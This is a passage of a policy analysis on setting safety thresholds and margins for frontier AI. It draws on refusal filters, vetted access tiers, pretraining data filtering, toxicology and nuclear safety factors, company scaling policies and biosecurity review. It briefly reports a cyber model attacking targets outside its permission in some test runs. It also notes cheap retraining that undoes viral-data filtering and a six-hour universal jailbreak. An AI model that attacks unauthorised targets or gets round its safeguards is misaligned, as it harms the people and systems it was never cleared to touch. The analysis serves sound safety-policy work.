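|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | About half |

In practice, a developer who makes a filter less sensitive usually misses more of the harmful requests too.

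The 1% filter stops about 1,010 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so it is worthwhile if an average harmful request does more damage than refusing 1,010 legitimate ones. That is clearly true of requests for help with a pandemic virus, but probably not of requests for phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison. A model can't detect whether the person in an intimate picture consented to it, but they think refusing all nudes is worthwhile, while refusing all emails would be hard to justify.

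The average also doesn't show which users the false alarms affect. If 500,000 of the 10 million requests are about biology and all the false alarms fall among them, the filter wrongly refuses one biology question in five, while people who write poems or plan holidays are unaffected.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses separate filters and monitoring to catch some of the rest.

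### Choosing the users instead

A developer can also leave an ability in the model and restrict who may use it, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber functions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, after the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced functions. OpenAI limited the ordinary version to code review and patching, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026).

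OpenAI already had an access programme for security work, called Daybreak. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models for more advanced tasks such as testing exploits. On 5 November, OpenAI extended early access to Astra, through the Blue tier, to more organisations and to individual researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Google and Anthropic have similar arrangements. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic rebuilt its programme around three levels of access.

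Vetting users can considerably improve the filter's trade-off between stopping harmful requests and blocking legitimate ones. Suppose vetted professionals send half of the 100,000 requests the filter wrongly stops, and one of the 100 harmful requests comes from someone who was wrongly approved. Turning the filter off for vetted users would allow 50,000 more legitimate requests and about one more harmful request.

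That depends on how good the vetting is. Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, told TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A licence shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. Justicz then used GPT-5.6 Sol to find, in two hours, a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers issued a fix.

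Defenders have the opposite complaint. In Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Justicz says that OpenAI seems to have made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws, and other professionals object that they work under limits while attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI says that "thousands" of professionals take part, which is few compared with the number of people who maintain software. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to admit more, because it sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Vetting may well exclude many defenders and still admit some attackers.

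### Taking the knowledge out of the training data

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues kept biological-threat text out of small models' training data, but their method still relied on a list, in this case a list of words. A program searched each training document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged documents that contained at least two. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

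Much of that material was probably harmless. In the final stage of training, the researchers tried a second program to check whether each flagged document was really about a dangerous topic, and it restored nearly half of them. The filtered models still did as well as unfiltered ones on tests of unrelated abilities. But these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't show.

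Someone who has the right text can also undo the protection cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the real obstacle. The fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

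That obstacle is much smaller for models that specialise in biology. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3, left many viruses out of the training data for their open versions. To test how well this works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. These models learn from the sequences of proteins instead of from sentences.

Filtering mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins. Larger models are generally better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models kept 99% of the normal improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences.

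But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost at most $80, for the largest model, and most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. Training on harmless examples also restored some of the ability. After training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone, the largest filtered model had closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. This makes it hard to separate viral knowledge from other knowledge about proteins.

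Vaccine researchers also want to predict viral mutations, so a filtered model is less useful to them. Maiwald and colleagues mention another technique that could help, in which developers steer the hazardous knowledge into a small part of the model during training. They then remove that part from the public version and keep it in a second version for trusted users. If this works in the largest models, it would weaken the argument that harmful abilities can't be separated from useful ones. So far, the scaling tests that Maiwald and colleagues cite for such methods only cover models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

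### A separate model for dangerous work

Another way to get something like a list of dangerous items is to put the dangerous ability in a separate product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, for authorised security research and released it on 5 November to selected customers in the Red tier. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only targets that the researcher has permission to test. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easy but forbidden targets, it went outside the permitted targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to Riley.

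Regulators could list and license a specialist hacking model such as GPT-6 Cyber, much as they license explosives, but the general model, Astra, would still be able to hack. Irregular, a security laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. The public version of Astra is therefore safer mainly because of its refusals and filters. A separate product would isolate the hacking ability only if the general model were much worse at hacking, and nobody has shown how to achieve that without also making it a worse programmer.

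### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor think all attempts to make a model safe in itself are inherently limited. They compare a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things. In their view, whether an answer is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as what will be attached to an email it writes. They want most defences placed where the harm would happen, as with the email scanners that already block phishing. They also expect investigators to do better than filters, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack that followed. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

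*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that frontier AI researchers typically study dangers that don't depend on one application, whereas traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Wang and colleagues likewise want regulators to focus on uses and their effects.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and the filtered models are a good example. A model that lacks useful information about a virus is safe in that one respect for every user, at least until someone retrains it or supplies the information.

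Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for emails and ordinary laboratory questions, where a harmful request and an innocent one can be identical. It is weaker for a request to build a complete attack on a protected system, because far fewer people have a good reason to send it. Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2024, they cited work that gave a low rating to the added risk from open models in finding software flaws, and suggested that testers watch for a system that could automate a complex chain of attack. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

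The disagreement matters most in practice for open weights. After a company publishes a model's weights, it can only provide the safety that is built into the model, and email providers, laboratories and the police have to provide the rest. A threshold for the model alone may be enough for such a company. A company that runs its own model is making a claim about a service, and it has to check that claim again whenever it lets in more users, as OpenAI did with Astra in November.

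## Whether default safety margins transfer to AI

An AI developer usually doesn't know how close its model is to being dangerous. Its tests may have missed an ability, its safeguards may fail, and users may find better ways to run the model. Toxicologists are often about as unsure about a chemical, so they set the limit well below the lowest dose that might do harm. This looks like the easiest physical-hazard method to borrow for AI, because safety margins are meant to allow for unknowns.

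### Why toxicologists divide by 100

The factor of 100 dates from 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it for food additives. They allowed a factor of 10 in case people were more sensitive than the test animals, and another 10 in case some people were more sensitive than others. They had little data for either number and called the result a good target, not an absolute yardstick.

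Toxicologists later split each 10 into two parts. One part covers how the body handles a substance, which includes how fast it absorbs, breaks down and excretes it. The other covers how strongly the tissues respond to the amount that reaches them. The pharmacologist Andrew Renwick proposed the split in 1993, and the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a version of it the next year:

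| Difference | How the body handles the substance | How the body responds | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |

The 4.0 has the best support. Small animals clear most chemicals faster for their weight than large ones do, and the rate rises roughly with body weight to the power of three-quarters. For the same dose per kilogram, a 70 kg person would therefore be exposed to more of the chemical than a small animal, by a factor of about:

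(70 ÷ 0.25)^0.25 ≈ 4.1 compared with a 250 g rat

(70 ÷ 0.03)^0.25 ≈ 7.0 compared with a 30 g mouse

The default factor of 4.0 for differences in how animals and humans handle a chemical suits rats but is too small for mice. Studies of medicines suggest that the 3.2 for differences in handling among people covers most healthy adults, but not always newborns or people who inherit a slow version of a liver enzyme. Toxicologists have less data on how tissues respond, so the two factors for tissue response are closer to convention. The overall factor of 10 between animals and humans is too small for thalidomide, which harmed human embryos at doses that do little to rats or mice.

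Companies and regulators can replace any of the four numbers if they have better data. For boron, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared how quickly the kidneys clear it in pregnant rats and pregnant women, and looked at how much this varies among women. In 2004 it used those results for the two handling factors and kept a default of 3.16 for each of the others:

3.3 × 3.16 × 2.0 × 3.16 ≈ 66

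Missing data can make the total larger. Since 1996, US law has required an extra factor of 10 for pesticides in food to protect children, and the EPA may use a different factor only if reliable data show that it would be safe for them. The agency advises its staff not to set a standard intake limit for a chemical if the combined factor would exceed 3,000, because too little is then known about it for the limit to mean much.

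### Stopping short of a chain reaction

Plants that handle uranium or plutonium must not let a chain reaction start by accident. Engineers measure how close they are with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the one before. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and at 1 it sustains itself. For fuel stored at American reactors, k must usually stay at or below 0.95 even if pure water floods the store:

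calculated k + allowance for errors in the calculation ≤ 0.95

A store with a calculated k of 0.92 and an allowance of 0.02 passes, but one with 0.94 and the same allowance fails, even though its total of 0.96 is still below 1. Engineers know roughly how wrong their calculations tend to be because laboratories have built many small assemblies that reached a k of 1 and compared them with the predictions.

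Other nuclear margins cover a particular mistake. About 820 g of uranium-235 dissolved in water can sustain a chain reaction. A common rule limits a container to 45% of this critical mass, or 369 g, so that a worker who accidentally fills it twice puts in 738 g, which is still safe. The rule doesn't protect against much larger errors. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan poured more than 16 kg of uranium into a tank with a limit of 2.4 kg, about seven times the limit, and two of them died.

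The values 100 and 0.95 are conventions, but they are useful defaults. Regulators set them before anyone sought approval for a particular dye or fuel store. They apply even when nobody has shown that the product is dangerous, and a company that wants a smaller margin has to produce evidence for it. Without a default, a company could argue for a small margin on the grounds that nobody had found a problem, even if nobody had looked very hard.

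### What the European Code requires

AI companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has the companies define measurable tiers of capability and use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they must do this "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

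- the sources of risk, "e.g. capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- the assessments, "e.g. under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- the safeguards, "e.g. mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted"

This is a good list of what can go wrong, but it sets no numerical margin and no default for a company that lacks data. One company could stop at half the threshold and another at nine-tenths, and both could call their margins appropriate. Measure 7.2 requires each company to give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. If the office compares these reports, it could eventually settle on a customary figure, which is roughly how the factor of 100 began.

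METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, repeats the requirement without adding a number, but it includes something close to a default for biological weapons. A company would presume that its model had reached the dangerous tier if the model scored about as well on biology tests as three models whose developers took precautions in 2025. The company would drop that presumption only if later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, showed otherwise.

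The trial by Hong and colleagues is that kind of evidence, but it didn't rule out a large effect, so a company that took the presumption seriously would have to keep it. A default should work that way, but this one only settles which side of the threshold to assume a model is on, not how far below the threshold the model needs to be.

The threshold can also move by more than a typical safety margin. In the August 2025 version of the template, the tier for AI research began with projects that take experts 8 hours. The November version raised this to 40 hours, with the same 50% success rate. METR says the template doesn't represent its recommendations, so the change doesn't show a company weakening a promise. But if experienced evaluators can reasonably choose either number, a twofold margin below one of them offers little reassurance.

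### Halfway to an expert

In February 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). It recommends that developers set thresholds conservatively because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may miss abilities. For models with open weights, it suggests setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway there. It also advises setting some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, since users can remove or get around nearly all safeguards.

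Raman and colleagues offer "halfway" only as an example and give no reason for choosing a half over a third or a tenth. It's also hard to apply. On the virology test that Anterola and colleagues cite, halfway to the experts' score would be 11%, and Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% three months after the proposal came out. It's implausible that the model was already far more dangerous than a virologist, so the test score is probably a poor measure of how close a model is to an expert's ability to do harm.

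Another of their suggestions has a better statistical basis. Raman and colleagues say that evaluators can compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of with the average. Take a threshold of doubling a novice's chance of success, and apply it to the trial by Hong and colleagues:

average estimate: 1.42, below the threshold of 2

upper end of the interval: 2.62, above the threshold

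The models pass when judged by the average but not by the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues would then run a larger study, which would narrow the interval. This margin shrinks only when someone collects more evidence, as a default margin should. But it covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. It doesn't account for better prompts, newer models or attackers more skilled than the volunteers.

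### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold.

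Suppose the real threshold is at 600 units of effective compute, so that the warning comes at 100:

model tested at 99 units: no warning

next test, after a fourfold increase: 396 units, warning

real threshold: 600 units

Even in this bad case, training would have another 50% to go before the threshold. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely while the evaluators worked. If a warning came and the next level of security wasn't ready, the company would pause. If it then found that the tests had been too cautious, it would write new ones and update the policy before resuming, so the margin could shrink only after an investigation.

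This is the best-justified margin that any AI company has published, but the justification covers only the test schedule. Anthropic hoped the buffer would also help with abilities its tests had missed, but didn't estimate how much of the sixfold margin this would use up. Engineers who keep k below 0.95 have observed what happens at 1, but no AI model had crossed the threshold, so it's also unclear how evaluators could know that a given test score was a sixfold increase away from danger.

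Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, also used early warnings. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning, with a buffer that it called adequate but didn't quantify. In 2025 the company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for one cyber threshold without reaching the threshold itself, and that in response it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

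Anthropic's October 2024 policy replaced its numerical margin with a qualitative one, allowing a model to keep its existing protections if it was "sufficiently below" the relevant thresholds, as quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The same revision lengthened the gap between tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the longer gap for now, but warns that having passed an earlier test by a wide margin will become less reassuring as models get closer to dangerous capabilities and progress speeds up.

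In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee said the company's tests had missed a significant amount of the models' ability, but the models were so far from the thresholds that it probably didn't matter. This is a fair argument for a weak model, but a company can't rely on that margin once it has trouble ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic was having that trouble by February 2026.

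The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and its table of thresholds includes no numerical buffer.

*Responsible Scaling*, by the research group IAPS, tentatively suggests a larger factor, with the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level set 100 times lower than the threshold for the fourth. Both thresholds are expressed as yearly risk before any safeguards. If the fourth level began at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the third would begin at 1 in a million.

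| Margin | Number | Reason for that number |
|---|---|---|
| Food additives | 100 | Convention, later partly supported by data |
| Uranium in a container | 45% of the critical mass | Covers one accidental double filling |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | None | None |
| Raman and colleagues | Halfway to expert level | None, offered as an example |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold in effective compute | Must exceed the fourfold gap between tests |
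| Anthropic, 2024 | "Sufficiently below" | None |
| IAPS | A hundredfold in yearly risk | Tentative |

### What a tenth of a test score means

An AI company whose threshold is 80% on a test can't divide it by ten the way a food regulator divides a dose. If each question has four options, a tenfold margin would set the warning level at 8%, but random guessing scores about 25%, so every model would trigger the warning. The company could apply the margin only to marks above guessing, which would raise the warning level to 30.5%. But that figure would still depend on the choice of questions, and an easier set would give the same model a different margin.

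A safety margin can be a difference rather than a ratio. The margin for stored nuclear fuel, for example, is 1 minus 0.95. Differences are also meaningful on scales that combine many AI benchmarks, even though the zero on those scales is arbitrary. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a margin of 0.4 units would equal about a year of progress at the typical rate, three months at the fastest rate in the study, and four years at the slowest. But a company would still need to know where on the scale the danger begins.

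Yearly risk, the unit IAPS chose, has a true zero, and a hundredth of a given risk has a clear meaning. But nobody can estimate the yearly risk from a model to within a factor of 100, so the margin could be smaller than the error in the estimate. Task length and computing power also have a true zero, and developers can measure them more accurately, so they are the most practical units for a tenfold margin.

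### How long a margin lasts

A tenfold margin on Quinoline Yellow is still tenfold after 20 years, because neither the dye nor the people who eat it have changed much. If a measure of AI ability keeps doubling, new models use the margin up:

time the margin lasts = doubling time × log2(margin)

A tenfold margin lasts for log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings. The table uses the seven- and four-month doubling times for task length, along with METR's faster estimate of 89 days for models since 2024.

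| Margin | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Tenfold | 23 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| A hundredfold | 47 months | 27 months | 19 months |
| A thousandfold | 70 months | 40 months | 29 months |

If the measured quantity doubles every four months, a warning threshold set 100 times below the dangerous level would give a regulator 27 months to react. The European compute threshold has already gone 33 months without a change. Making the margin ten times larger would add only 13 months.

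Using up the margin isn't always a failure, because a model is supposed to cross the warning line first, and the company can then prepare its safeguards within the margin that remains. A company that tests every model before release doesn't need a margin for growth between models. But it still needs one for what the tests miss and for improvements that users make after release, and both come out of the same tenfold margin. If a test understates a model's task length by a factor of five, only a factor of two is left for growth, which uses that up in four months rather than 13.

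Cryptographers have the same problem and have found a good answer to it. Every extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of trying all the possible keys, while computers keep getting faster. In 1996, a group of leading cryptographers judged that 75 bits was the minimum for adequate protection at the time. To protect data for 20 years, they assumed that computing power would double every 18 months:

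240 months ÷ 18 months ≈ 13.3 doublings, rounded up to 14 bits

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 90 bits. This included a margin of more than 16,000-fold to allow for 20 years of advances in computing, and the longer keys slowed encryption only slightly. A wide margin in AI would sacrifice much more usefulness. If a company restricted a model's programming ability to 16,000 times below the dangerous level, it would have no product left to sell. Cryptographers also know how much work it takes to try every key, though even they can't rule out that someone will find a shortcut.

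### Margins in months, effort and attackers' hours

A company could state its margin directly in time, for example by promising to have safeguards ready a year before a model is likely to cross the threshold. The warning line would then follow from the rate of progress:

warning line = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a threshold at 40-hour tasks and a lead time of 12 months, the warning would come at about 12-hour tasks if task length doubles every seven months, 5-hour tasks if it doubles every four, and 2.3-hour tasks if it doubles every 89 days. The margin would widen automatically as progress sped up. Measure 1.1 of the Code already has companies estimate when they will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, so they have some of the figures they would need. But a company would have to trust a forecast, and a sudden jump in ability could eliminate the whole year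 of warning at once.

A safety margin could also be measured in effort. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could bring out the dangerous ability. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is up to $1 million of extra training, software and prompting. Anthropic pointed out that someone who stole the model could remove its refusals for less than this, so refusals wouldn't count in the model's favour.

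Evaluators could extend the idea by spending ten times as much on a test as they expect an attacker to spend on an attack. Money has a true zero, so a tenfold margin is meaningful, and an auditor can check it more easily than most margins by reading the bills. Such a test would have found abilities that appear with a larger token budget, but it might have missed GPT-4 Turbo's skill at exploiting buffer overflows, since the first team could have spent heavily on running the model with the wrong software.

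The natural unit for a safeguard's margin is the attacker's time. Testing laboratories already rate safes this way. A safe with an American TL-30 rating has withstood 30 minutes of work by experts with tools, and a bank can choose a rating based on how quickly the police will arrive. Under METR's template, companies would verify that thousands of hours of expert attack can't produce a universal jailbreak for a model with dangerous biological abilities. If a company expected a determined group to spend 300 hours, 3,000 hours of testing without a successful attack would be a tenfold margin. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

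This is probably the most promising of the three, because it measures something a company can improve without making the model less useful. But attackers can share a jailbreak, unlike an opened safe, so the margin protects only until the first success. After that, the company has to rely on how fast it can make repairs.

### What data would justify a default

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out mathematically how far behind a set of tests is likely to be. They place all dangers on one scale, assume that tests beyond a model's true level always fail, and take the most severe danger that the tests detect as a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere on the scale, the chance that they have noticed a crossing is:

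1 − e^(−r × d)

Here, r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model has gone past the warning line. The chance of a warning reaches 95% when r × d is about 3, so a company that wanted that chance of a warning before the real threshold would have to put the warning line about 3/r below it. If it doubled the sensitivity, it could halve the margin. A margin should depend on evidence in this way, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity is difficult to estimate. Real dangers also don't all fit on one scale.

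A more direct way is to collect past mistakes. For each of many models, researchers would compare the ability reported at release with the most that anyone had drawn out of the same model a year later, on the same tasks and in a unit with a true zero, such as task length. The default would then be a factor large enough for nearly all of them. Nuclear engineers use a standard calculation to decide how many cases they need. If the true 95% level were higher than every one of n independent cases, the chance of that happening would be 0.95^n, and:

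0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%

With 59 fair comparisons, researchers could use the largest gap as the default safety margin and be 95% confident that it covered at least 95% of similar models. The Code's mention of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" suggests this kind of approach, and the AI Office could start collecting the figures from the reports it receives.

Nobody has such a collection yet. Most published gaps were noticed because they were large, and many are reported as percentage scores, which don't convert into a factor. The 59 models would also have to be similar to the next one. Models now gain more from long runs than they used to, so gaps measured in 2024 may understate those in 2027. Toxicologists have less of this problem because they test each new chemical on much the same kinds of rat.

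AI regulators don't have to wait for all this. Lehman and Fitzhugh had no such collection either, and a tenfold margin in task length, adopted by convention and open to revision, would be easier to enforce than an "appropriate" one. It would also stop companies from choosing their margins after seeing their results. But a margin can cover only so much ignorance. If the gaps turned out to be several hundredfold, or if nobody could say within a factor of ten where the danger began, it would be more honest to set no number, as the EPA does when its factors exceed 3,000. A developer can instead assume that the model has the dangerous ability and protect it accordingly, as several companies did with biology in 2025.

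## Whether criteria-based review transfers to AI

When nobody can justify a numerical threshold, a regulator can still ask qualified people to judge each case. Hospitals do this before they allow experiments on patients. The procedure usually has five steps. A broad trigger sends any project that might be a problem to review, and the applicant sets out the facts in a case file. Reviewers compare those facts with stated properties, such as "could spread between people", or purposes, such as "for medical use". They then approve the project, refuse it or attach conditions, and the applicant must return for another review if the facts change.

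Criteria-based review is attractive for AI because it doesn't require a unit of measurement. But it works only if reviewers see the relevant facts and reach similar answers in similar cases.

### Chemical weapons, defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules determine what inspectors check, but its ban treats every toxic chemical, whether or not it is listed, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

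The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check a claim about intentions against something they can see. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of sarin. If it has 500 kg, inspectors can reject that explanation based on the quantity alone.

The definition also covers unlisted chemicals. The Novichok smeared on a door handle in the 2018 Salisbury attack was not on any schedule at the time, but it was already a chemical weapon because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. Chlorine isn't on the schedules either, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. It took until January 2023 for OPCW investigators to find reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

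Purposes can be ambiguous too. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Members of the convention didn't settle whether spraying such chemicals counts as law enforcement until 2021, when they voted that it does not.

### Seven kinds of experiment

Purpose is a poorer guide in biology, because a researcher with harmless intentions can still produce something dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. American reviewers of "dual-use" research therefore look at what an experiment might produce.

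The criteria for reviewing high-risk life sciences research go back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review. The current rules, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), name seven outcomes. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) points out that most of these outcomes come from the Fink report.

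| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Weaken a vaccine or a helpful immune response |
| Make a microbe resist useful antibiotics or antivirals | Make it resist useful treatments or preventives, or escape detection |
| Help it escape diagnosis or detection | Included in the entry above |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Make its effects more harmful |
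| Make it spread more easily | Make it more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate |
| Change which species it infects | Change which species or tissues it infects |
| Help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate entry |
| No entry | Make people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No entry | Recreate an extinct or eradicated agent |

For years, the government combined its review criteria with a list of agents and toxins. The 2012 rules applied seven categories of experiment to only 15 agents and toxins, so the same experiment on an unlisted one needed no review. In 2014 officials gave research institutions their own duties, and in 2017 they added guidance on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

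A 2024 policy replaced these rules. It used the phrase "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead of "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024) calls somewhat vague. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of earlier policy, gave the new policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review.

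The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called the policy's oversight insufficient and told officials to revise or replace the policy (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded its version of the 2024 rules. It also stopped taking applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which brought back the vague phrase. The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

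Under the new policy, a virologist who wants federal money must first decide whether her project could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and sign a statement either way. If it could, she and a review group at her university write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The group needs at least five experts with no conflict of interest. If a government agency wants to fund the project, she and the group add a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the dangerous result, and send both to a single national review body. That body aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

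The plan becomes a condition of the grant, and the university group checks at least once a year that the researcher is following it. If her work may have crossed into the banned category, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she breaks the rules, she and her university can lose up to five years of federal funding. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who said their work raised no concern.

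The government won't fund research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and serious consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome can go to review, and "potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) calls the distinction critical, but the policy puts no number on "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood". If one reviewer thinks a substantial risk starts at 10% and another thinks it starts at 50%, the first would treat a project with a 20% chance of making a virus more transmissible as banned, and the second would treat it as eligible for review.

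Lipsitch was less pleased this time, saying the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad definitions could impede work on infectious diseases. Wain-Hobson welcomed case-by-case review of the grey areas, because no list can cover everything biologists might do.

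Vague criteria can become clearer as officials publish guidance and reviewers build up a record of decisions. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. The executive order's suspension of suspect research stays in force until they have issued it and the review bodies exist. Private funders can still pay for research that the government won't fund, and officials acknowledge that stopping it would take a new law.

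### Do reviewers agree?

Little evidence exists on how dual-use reviewers decide. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that in the years after the Fink report, institutions published little about how they carried out these reviews. Studies of other kinds of expert review are not encouraging. In a 2018 experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers scored 25 real NIH grant applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications.

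*Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* assigned three reviewers to each of 36 articles. All three agreed on the study's basic design for only 12 articles. Their agreement on the articles' overall strength was 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

After discussion, the group settled on the lowest rating any reviewer had given for 21 of the 27 articles that got a group rating, and one step higher for the other six. The researchers took this as a sign that reviewers find more problems together than alone. This is plausible, because if each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. But the same result would appear if the harshest reviewer tended to win the argument.

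A board can also contradict itself. In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and the US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that their papers omit some details. In March 2012, after both teams revised their manuscripts, the board backed publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes another problem with the original advice. One team was in the Netherlands and one journal was international, so no authority could decide who should see the missing details.

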